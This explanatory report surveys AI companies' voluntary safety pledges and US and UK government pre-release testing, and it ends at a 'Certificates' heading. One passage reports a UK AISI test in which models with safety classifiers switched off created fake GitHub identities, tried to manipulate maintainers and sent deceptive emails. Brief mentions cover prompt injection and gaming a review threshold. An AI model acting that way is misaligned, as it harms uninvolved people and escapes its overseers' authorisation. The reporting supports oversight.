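# AI companies' voluntary safety commitments to governments and customers

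## What AI companies have promised governments since 2023

A few companies build the world's most capable AI models. Since 2023, most of them have made public promises to governments about doing so safely, though very little of what they promised is required by law. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect the files that make up a model from theft, and publish some of their test results. In the autumn of 2026, some also promised to hire outside auditors or build ways to shut a model down.

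The promises concern *frontier models*, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. The frontier moves quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when companies made the first of these promises in the summer of 2023, but it no longer is.

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no law required the company to make and that carries no penalty of its own if the company breaks it. A company that breaks one may still lose customers or be penalized under another law if a court treats the promise as a misleading statement to buyers.

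Some commitments require a company to publish a *safety framework*, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. For example, a company might write that if a model can give a beginner real help towards a biological weapon, it will not release that model to the public until certain safeguards work. Each company writes its own framework, so one company's threshold can be much higher than another's.

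The central question is whether promises like these can give the industry a *common floor*, a minimum of safety practice that every developer of frontier models meets. The worst performer sets that floor. If nineteen of twenty developers test whether each new model can help with biological weapons and the twentieth doesn't, the industry has a high average but no floor, because anyone who wants the untested model can use it.

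### Four tests of a floor

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways a voluntary measure can fail. A company can decline to join, claim to take part but do nothing, carry out only some of what the government asked, or act in ways that outsiders can't verify. These failures suggest four tests for any set of promises that might serve as a minimum standard.

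A set of promises has to pass four tests. *Coverage* is whether the promises bind every relevant developer. *Content* is whether the minimum they set is specific enough that a company could clearly fall short of it; a promise to "take safety seriously" is too vague. *Checking* is whether someone outside the company can tell if it has kept its promises. *Consequence* is whether a company is worse off for breaking them. Passing some of the tests is not enough. For example, if twenty companies signed a precise, well-audited pledge and a twenty-first did not, the company that didn't sign would still set the minimum.

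### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced the first major set of commitments, eight in all, made by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen companies.

Going by the summary that Wang and colleagues give, the companies promised to:

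1. Red-team their models, that is, test them by deliberately trying to make them behave harmfully, using both their own staff and outsiders. The risks to cover included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber capabilities and control of autonomous systems.
2. Share information with governments and with each other about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get round safeguards.
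3. Protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) through cybersecurity, safeguards against insiders and limits on staff access.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, for example by paying bounties.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways of tracing AI-generated sound and images.
6. Report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and how they performed in safety tests.
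7. Research the risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy, and give their trust and safety teams real standing.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer, and support the training of students and workers.

These commitments vary widely in how specific they are. Running a bounty programme is a specific action, but it is hard to think of evidence that would show a company had broken the seventh commitment, in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues found that the text gave them no way to decide whether a company had done enough, so to score the signatories they had to break the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators of their own. Some promises also did not suit some of the companies that made them. For example, several of those that pledged to guard model weights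 largely do not develop models.

The importance of the commitments depends on their scope clause, which is easy to overlook. The July version applied to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier included GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Read literally, the clause excluded every model then on the market. It also excluded any new model that only matched the best, so a company could avoid the commitments by never surpassing the leading model. For the September signatories, the White House changed the point of comparison to the most advanced model produced by "the company making the commitment". This suited the new signatories, many of which trailed the leaders, because the commitments now applied whenever a company surpassed its own best model. A company's less capable releases were still exempt, even if they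 were more capable than the models that had prompted the pledge.

The arrangements for checking compliance were weaker still. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. Nobody created a body to monitor the other seven or set a deadline for companies to report, which Wang and colleagues call a key design flaw. They suggest that each company publish a transparency report six months after it signs. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The next administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the companies' commitments, so by their own terms they still apply.

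### Seoul, May 2024

Ten months after the first White House announcement, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Signatories from outside the United States included Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI of China. Elon Musk's xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments in 2023, also signed. Four more companies signed later, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

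The central promise each signatory made at Seoul was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company was to set thresholds, meaning levels of risk it would regard as intolerable unless it could reduce them. It was also to explain how it would test whether a model was approaching a threshold, what safeguards it would apply, and what it would do if the model crossed it. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

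The signatories also agreed to be open about how they carried out these commitments, except for details that would create risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They agreed to explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments and academics played in assessing the risks.

On paper, the promise not to build is the most demanding commitment AI companies have made to governments in any of these documents. But each company chooses its own threshold, so a developer that sets one very high, or words it vaguely, can honour the Seoul commitments in full without ever stopping anything. The deadline made a small part of the pledge easy for outsiders to check, since anyone could see in February 2025 whether a company had published a framework. It was much harder to find out whether the framework was any good and whether staff followed it.

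Governments collected other pledges in the same years. In October 2023, the G7 countries issued an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima process. Canada also has a voluntary code for generative AI. In 2024, the White House obtained separate commitments against image-based sexual abuse, which Wang and colleagues consider better designed in some respects than the 2023 set. In December 2024, Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, developers promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages, commitments that have little to do with dangerous capabilities.

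### The White House Accord, September 2026

The next American document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, came out of a more anxious period. During 2026 AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own using tools, had broken into the systems of outside organisations. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme that let the government examine frontier models before release. On 29 September he met technology executives at the White House, and he and six companies signed the one-page accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

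The document, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", sets out four layers of control, each monitoring the one below it. The National Law Review, a legal publication, describes them as follows.

Internal controls form the bottom layer. The company monitors what its models can do and how well their behaviour matches what it intended, both during training and after release. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, along with the possibility that a model might hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. In the next layer, an internal team checks whether the controls work and whether engineers are fixing the problems those controls reveal. An independent external auditor or evaluator then checks the same things. The top layer is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and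 ensures that the company deals with their findings.

If a model in training starts probing a network it isn't authorised to access, the monitoring should raise an alarm. If it doesn't, the internal team ought to notice the gap when it tests the monitoring. If that team is too close to the engineers to report the gap, or too junior for anyone to listen, the auditor ought to find it and can report it to directors, who can overrule managers in a hurry to release the model. Banks and listed companies already work in much this way, which counts in the Accord's favour because lawyers and accountants know how to build such a system.

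The auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate as the company intended, so a company with weak controls could receive a clean report if they work exactly as designed. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests the model itself. The Accord has no technical standard for what an auditor must test, and the four layers include no level of danger at which a company has to stop.

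National Law Review observes that the signatories did not settle who counts as an independent auditor, what qualifications an auditor needs, what methods to use or what to report. A company may choose and pay its own auditor and need not publish the results, so the public may have to rely on the company's claim that it passed. The signatories also did not specify what the board committee must do if it learns of a serious problem.

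No federal agency supervises the agreement, and there are no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and it is not binding in any other way. A sentence near the end reads, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets "Over time" as a decision against legislating now.

They also noticed that the Accord's wording extends far beyond its signatories. The Accord says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and purports to speak for everyone "training and deploying frontier models". Few companies train such models, but very many deploy them by building them into products and services, and only the six signatories have agreed to anything. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which is almost the only part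 of the Accord that could lead to a shared minimum. Crowell & Moring warn that this commitment may also raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

For two months the Accord had no timetable. Then on 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set some dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement. (The statement names SpaceX where the September lists have xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.)

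| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting in place internal controls that monitor models' alignment in critical areas, so that models do not enter digital or technical systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for internal controls in place |
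| 31 January 2027 | "Will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

These dates are an improvement on 2023, when the companies accepted none. By February 2027 an outsider can at least ask each of the six companies whether it has an auditor and who that is. The companies agreed outright to hire an auditor, but they will only "aim" to have the board committee meet, although that committee is the only layer with the power to overrule management. The auditor is also due a month before the minimum standards are, so it may spend its first weeks auditing against unfinished standards.

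The phrase "minimum internal standards" could also mean either that the six companies will adopt one shared minimum or that each will set its own. A shared minimum would be the closest thing yet to a written floor, though only for those six. Separate minimums would be internal policies of the kind that most of the six already promised at Seoul. The word "internal" seems to favor the second reading.

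### The Paris Call, November 2026

On 9 November, six weeks after the White House ceremony, President Macron of France held a meeting at the Élysée Palace with about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. The meeting followed contacts between governments and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June. The participants produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and this time governments signed as parties and made promises of their own.

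The declaration has three parts. In the first, governments, researchers and developers commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. The second part covers who is responsible for what. The third covers early warning. The signatories want to classify incidents in the same way and tell each other promptly about serious ones, and governments commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels they can use without fear of retaliation.

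The second part of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) matters most for AI companies. In it, developers commit without qualification to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". On a literal reading, a company whose existing practice is to allow no outside evaluators could sign this and change nothing.

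Developers also commit to install fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control". The promise extends to training and internal use, which matters because models can do damage before they are released. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot shut down a copy running on someone else's machine. Several signatories publish such models, so for those models their promise covers only the copies they run themselves.

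The commitments that follow use weaker verbs and don't oblige developers to achieve a specific result by a specific date. Developers "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, and "recognize the importance" of continuous risk management and rigorous internal red-teaming. They are "committed to working on" a clear governance structure.

One sentence in the declaration is much stronger than the rest. The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that the responsible authorities in each country have set or accepted, with those authorities overseeing the companies and independent outsiders evaluating them. If such standards had existed, this promise alone would have come close to setting a minimum level of safety. But it commits companies to nothing in a country until the authorities there set or accept a standard, which the companies may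 have to meet anyway.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the declaration for lacking enforcement. Stanciuc also notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The Canadian technology publication BetaKit likewise finds it unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

The Canadian and Dutch governments list different signatories to the Paris call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's page, published some hours later, lists nine states and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

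Canada's list of signatories is safer to use than the later Dutch one, which includes Japan. Japan's government has said that it did not sign. El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي* quotes the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, as saying that Tokyo did not want to prejudge any particular approach at this stage. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, also reports that Japan's prime minister left the document unsigned. The nine states on the Dutch page are exactly France and the eight countries whose leaders attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so Dutch officials most likely copied the guest list. The declaration remains open to new signatures, so Canada's list may be incomplete.

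The official copies differ in their wording too. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and in the Dutch text, the parties agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian copy omits "verification". Its wording may be left over from an earlier draft, but the omission is strange because all these pledges have been short on verification.

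### Who has signed what

The table covers every company on the four lists, using the Canadian list for Paris. It also has a row for large Chinese developers that appear on none of the lists.

| Company | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
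| Nvidia | September 2023 | Yes (joined later) | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | September 2023 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia | No | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon, Inflection | July 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| IBM | September 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | No | No |
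| Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | No | No | No |
| G42, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute | No | Yes | No | No |
| Magic | No | Yes (joined later) | No | No |
| Zhipu AI | No | Yes | No | No |
| MiniMax, 01.AI | No | Yes (joined later) | No | No |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | No | No | No | No |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both of the 2026 documents, and they are the only companies on all four lists. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed just the Accord, while Microsoft and Mistral signed just the Paris Call. The two texts overlap in part, so each company's commitments depend on which it signed. Google agreed in the Accord to an auditor and a board committee but did not join the Paris Call's promise about shutdown mechanisms. Microsoft made that promise but did not agree to the Accord's auditor or board committee.

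Governments were also divided. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the Paris meeting, but neither the US nor China signed.

Nine of the twenty companies that eventually joined the Seoul commitments signed at least one of the 2026 documents. Among large American companies, Amazon and Apple signed neither. Amazon's absence is more surprising because it was one of the original seven signatories in 2023 and also signed at Seoul. No Chinese developer signed either document, though Zhipu AI had signed at Seoul and MiniMax and 01.AI joined those commitments later. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which publish the weights of capable models for anyone to download, have signed none of the four documents.

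## How governments test AI models with the companies' consent

Most of the companies' promises to governments leave companies to test their own models, but the US and UK governments also do some of the testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examines models for the US Commerce Department, often before public release, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work in Britain. Neither can require a company to provide a model, so they can test one before release only if the company agrees.

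CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, but its main job stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

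### How CAISI tests a model

The process starts with a written agreement. In August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do, usually without making it enforceable in court. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. NIST presented the work as building on the White House commitments of 2023.

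On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its two earlier agreements to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware concluded in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major American frontier laboratory now took part. That leaves out Meta, which also builds large models and has since signed the White House Accord.

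Companies also benefit from this testing. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said CAISI's technical and national security expertise complements the company's own testing. Government scientists are better placed than a software company to judge whether a model's answer about a nerve agent would help a real weapons programme, because much of the information needed for comparison is secret.

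Once there is an agreement, the company gives CAISI access to a model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. If an ordinary chatbot refuses to write code to break into a water company's control system, the tester learns that the safeguard worked that time, but not whether the model could have written the code. CAISI wants to measure that ability directly because a criminal could use all of it by finding a way around the safeguard, or by stealing the model's weights and removing the safeguard.

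These results describe a version of the model that ordinary customers never use. Testers have to examine the product with its safeguards on to find out how well it resists misuse. The agreements also provide for testing after release, when the finished product is available.

CAISI looks for a fairly narrow set of dangers. Its mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also looks for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and foreign influence in models from rival countries. The mandate doesn't mention bias, privacy or bad medical advice, which may matter more to a hospital buying an AI system.

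Experts from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where staff can compare a model's answers with secret information, though this limits what they can tell the public.

CAISI can then give the company its findings. In 2024 the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic, working closely with its British counterpart. By 2026 NIST described one purpose of the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements". If CAISI found that a model could plan an attack on a power station, the company would decide whether to retrain it, add a filter, delay the release or do nothing, because the agreements give CAISI no power to make that decision.

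In its announcements, NIST mentions no pass mark or certificate and doesn't say whether a company may quote the findings to its customers. A company can truthfully tell a customer that the government tested its model, but the customer won't learn from this how the model performed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements also gave the public no view of the testing.

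By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST's figure appears to cover tests both before and after release. It is good evidence that companies do hand over their models for testing. But NIST did not list the models, the dangers its staff found or the changes companies made, so it is unclear from the figure whether testing made any model safer.

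CAISI does this work with little money and no permanent legal standing. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press article published in La Nación in November 2026, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job after four days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, leaving the head of NIST to act as director as well.

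Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the centre might now alter or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, and outsiders who can't see the findings would struggle to tell whether the centre had toned them down.

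### Executive Order 14409

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model was far ahead of others in cybersecurity, which alarmed governments, banks and utilities. By early May the White House was reportedly considering a compulsory review of models before release. President Trump chose a voluntary review instead, signing Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order asks companies to give the government early access to their most capable models.

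The final order allows up to 30 days for the review. An earlier draft allowed 90, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defended the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security".

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a process with these steps:

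1. Officials build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of what AI models can do in cybersecurity.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition.
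4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". Officials must protect the company's secrets and guard against leaks by insiders.
5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

A trusted partner might be a bank or an electricity company, which could use the model to find and fix security flaws in its own software before attackers had an equally capable tool. The 30 days end when the model is released to these partners, which can be some time before the public release. Because "up to" sets no minimum, a company that gave the government three days would still be taking part on a literal reading.

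The order defines a covered model only by its cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not be covered. CAISI might still test such a model, because its agreements cover biological risks.

It is also unclear how CAISI's work fits with the new scheme. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge, while the director of NIST only advises them. Under its current mandate, CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, so a company may now have to deal with two groups of government testers.

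The order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so if a company skipped the review and its model then helped criminals break into a hospital, the hospital could not sue under the order.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, noted that the scheme might miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the problem. The order also relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who will pay for the work.

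### The framework that the White House did not publish

The deadline for designing the process was 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day officials discussed it with companies at the White House. Its status was still a little unclear, because Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the text at the meeting as a current draft. The administration said it did not plan to publish the framework, and it had not done so by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

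The public's information comes from people familiar with the discussions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that a covered model is one that is closed-source (the developer keeps the weights to itself), has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined either of the last two terms. If so, even a company that wanted to comply might not know whether its model was covered.

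Officials reportedly want models that are as close to launch-ready as possible, which makes the results more relevant to the product customers will get. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it. The company's employees would also have limited access.

That last condition would cover a company's internal use of an unreleased model. Nolan notes that many earlier proposals for overseeing AI missed this kind of use. But the condition also gives companies a reason to stay out of the scheme, because a company that relied on its newest model for its own research might lose the use of it for up to a month.

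The reported framework excludes open-weight models. This is a strange omission for a pre-release review, because developers can't recall these models once they are released. The framework also excludes the models that most worry US officials, which come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, although these Chinese companies probably wouldn't have sent their unreleased models to the NSA anyway. CAISI can still test the models after release, but by then they are available to everyone.

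Smaller laboratories fear instead that customers will treat a government review as a seal of approval and buy closed models from the largest companies, even though a developer of open models might have taken just as much care without having a review. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they weren't sure whether they could submit a model. Others thought the exclusion might help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles.

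They also object to how the administration drew up the rules. Forlini's sources said that various smaller companies attended the August meeting, but Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. The companies with the most to gain from requirements that their rivals can't meet may therefore have had the most influence over the framework. Because the text is secret, outsiders can't judge whether they used that influence.

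### Testing in Britain

UK AISI, which Britain set up in 2023, also relies on companies' consent. It routinely tests advanced models before release and has several times CAISI's budget, but the companies it most needs to deal with are American.

In a July 2026 evaluation, the institute ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan reports that it deliberately connected the models to the internet and turned off key safety classifiers, the filters that normally detect and block dangerous cyber requests.

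The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, tried to manipulate the people who maintain software there, and sent deceptive emails. GitHub confirmed that this broke its terms of service.

UK AISI said that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so they weren't 19 separate incidents. Many of them could have come from a single run that went wrong, which means the gap between 17 and two doesn't show that Mythos 5 is eight times as likely to misbehave. Because the institute had switched off safeguards, the result also doesn't show how often the models would do this when customers use them.

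The test showed that both models could turn from a test environment to real targets without permission, and the institute's researchers still don't fully understand why the models did so. The institute's precautions also failed to stop the models from reaching outsiders who had never agreed to take part. It is now building network controls and real-time monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier.

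Two months later, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems first, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model.

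Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that British officials also played down the effect of the American request. However, they could not make either company hand over a model.

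The Trump administration soon dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report on 11 October relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give the institute early access without displeasing the White House. This administration or a later one could still repeat the request.

### Powers outside the agreements

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can compel a company to hand over a model or order it to delay a release. The American government can still restrict models in other ways. In June 2026 it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Forlini says effectively took them off the market. Officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before the company could offer them again.

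Export controls limit the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Business Standard, the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company that sells over the internet would find it hard to block every foreign user without also blocking Americans. So the government in effect delayed a product, though it used trade law, and neither CAISI's agreements nor Executive Order 14409 gave it that power.

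Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls the unpublished framework a "de facto licensing regime". He has a point about the pressure on companies to join a voluntary review, since a request is harder to refuse when it comes from a government that recently stopped another company's sales. But a licence would normally have published conditions that apply to every developer. The government's action against Anthropic gave other companies a reason to cooperate but did not make clear what standard their models had to meet.

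The government was also one of Anthropic's customers. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, meaning that its products may endanger the military systems that use them. According to Tom's Hardware, it did so after Anthropic refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set out a plan to phase out the government's use of Anthropic's tools over six months. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still unresolved in early May.

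That same spring, Anthropic was renegotiating its testing agreement with CAISI. The Washington Post reported at the time that White House officials were also worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, even though he had given up shares in the company to become CAISI's director.

The agreement survived all this, which suggests that technical cooperation can withstand a bad political quarrel. However, it is hard to call the government a disinterested tester when one department was examining a company's models and another was trying to stop using them. The dispute also shows that customers don't always push suppliers towards more caution. Here a very large customer wanted fewer restrictions and moved to drop the supplier that kept them.

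### What customers see, and the argument over secrecy

Customers can read some of what government testers find, but how much depends heavily on who made the model. The recent CAISI evaluations that NIST lists include DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which is made by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Both are open-weight Chinese models, so CAISI could download them without promising anyone confidentiality. NIST has published no comparable list of findings from the 40 or more evaluations it announced in May. Businesses may therefore find it easier to learn the US government's assessment of a Chinese model than of an American one.

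Even these reports may have become rarer. In August Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. NIST has still issued guidance under the CAISSI name on preparing for incidents while training and evaluating models, which may help developers but won't help customers compare products.

Federal agencies may be better served than other customers. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI through a programme called USAi. Private companies and the public have no such arrangement with CAISI.

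There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A test loses value once developers know what is in it, because they can train a model on the questions until it scores well without becoming any safer. With the NSA's benchmark, a developer might also train a model to score just below the level at which the government would want to review it.

The findings can also be dangerous. A detailed account of how a model broke into a hospital's network would help anyone who wanted to do the same. Companies also have less reason to give a government access to an unreleased model if the government might reveal how the model works. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract malicious actors, which would be a reason to guard the files closely.

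These arguments support hiding the test questions and the most sensitive results, but they are much weaker as a defence of hiding the rules. The White House could say which kinds of model it reviews, who reviews them and what happens if the reviewers find a problem, without revealing its tests. Forlini could not establish whether the White House kept the framework private for security reasons or because it didn't want outsiders' input.

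Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public can't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the testing so that people can see and question it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise calls for verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions.

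UK AISI's July evaluation suggests how much a government could publish without doing harm. The institute named both models and said which safeguards it had switched off. It counted the unauthorised actions and described the behaviour behind them, including behaviour that reflected badly on its own controls. Readers can learn that the models might deceive strangers in pursuit of a goal without learning how to make them do it.

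## What AI companies offer customers as reassurance

Businesses that buy AI rarely see the results of government testing, so they depend mostly on what the seller gives them. This can include a report on the model, a certificate from an outside assessor or promises in the contract. An insurer may also cover some of the remaining risk. Publishing a report creates very little obligation to its readers, but a contractual promise to pay a customer's copyright damages may cost the seller millions.

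### Information about the model

The most detailed public document is usually the system card, the report a company publishes with a new model. It describes what the model can do, which safety tests the company and any outside testers ran, what they found, and which safeguards the company added.

A manufacturer that wants an AI agent to order its parts might learn from a good system card how often prompt injection worked on the model. In prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in an email or web page to take control of an agent. The card might also describe tests in which the model took actions that nobody had asked for. Both kinds of information are useful to a company about to give a model access to its purchasing account.

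But the card can't show how the agent will work with the manufacturer's suppliers, catalogue and software. The developer tested the model with its own instructions and tools, and the manufacturer will add different ones. A model that handled email safely in those tests could still do a lot of damage with a company credit card and no spending limit. The developer also chooses which tests to report, so the cards of two rival models may not be comparable on what matters to the buyer.

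A system card is also unlikely to be part of the contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain an integration clause, which makes the terms and the documents they incorporate the parties' entire understanding about the service. The clause lists the usage policy, the data processing addendum and the price page, among others, but not system cards or Anthropic's safety framework. If a card reported that a model resisted 99 per cent of malicious instructions and the manufacturer's agent then obeyed one, the manufacturer couldn't claim breach of contract based on that figure. It might have a claim under other law if the card was misleading.

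A usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with a model, can also look like a safety promise. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) describes such policies as one way to "set clear expectations for the use of our products". They mainly place obligations on the customer. Anthropic's terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use the service, and a customer that breaks the policy can lose access. The policy may still reassure honest businesses because it also applies to other customers.

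Companies also run online trust portals, where customers can read about security practices and request confidential documents. The most valuable of these documents are usually reports by outside assessors.

### Certificates

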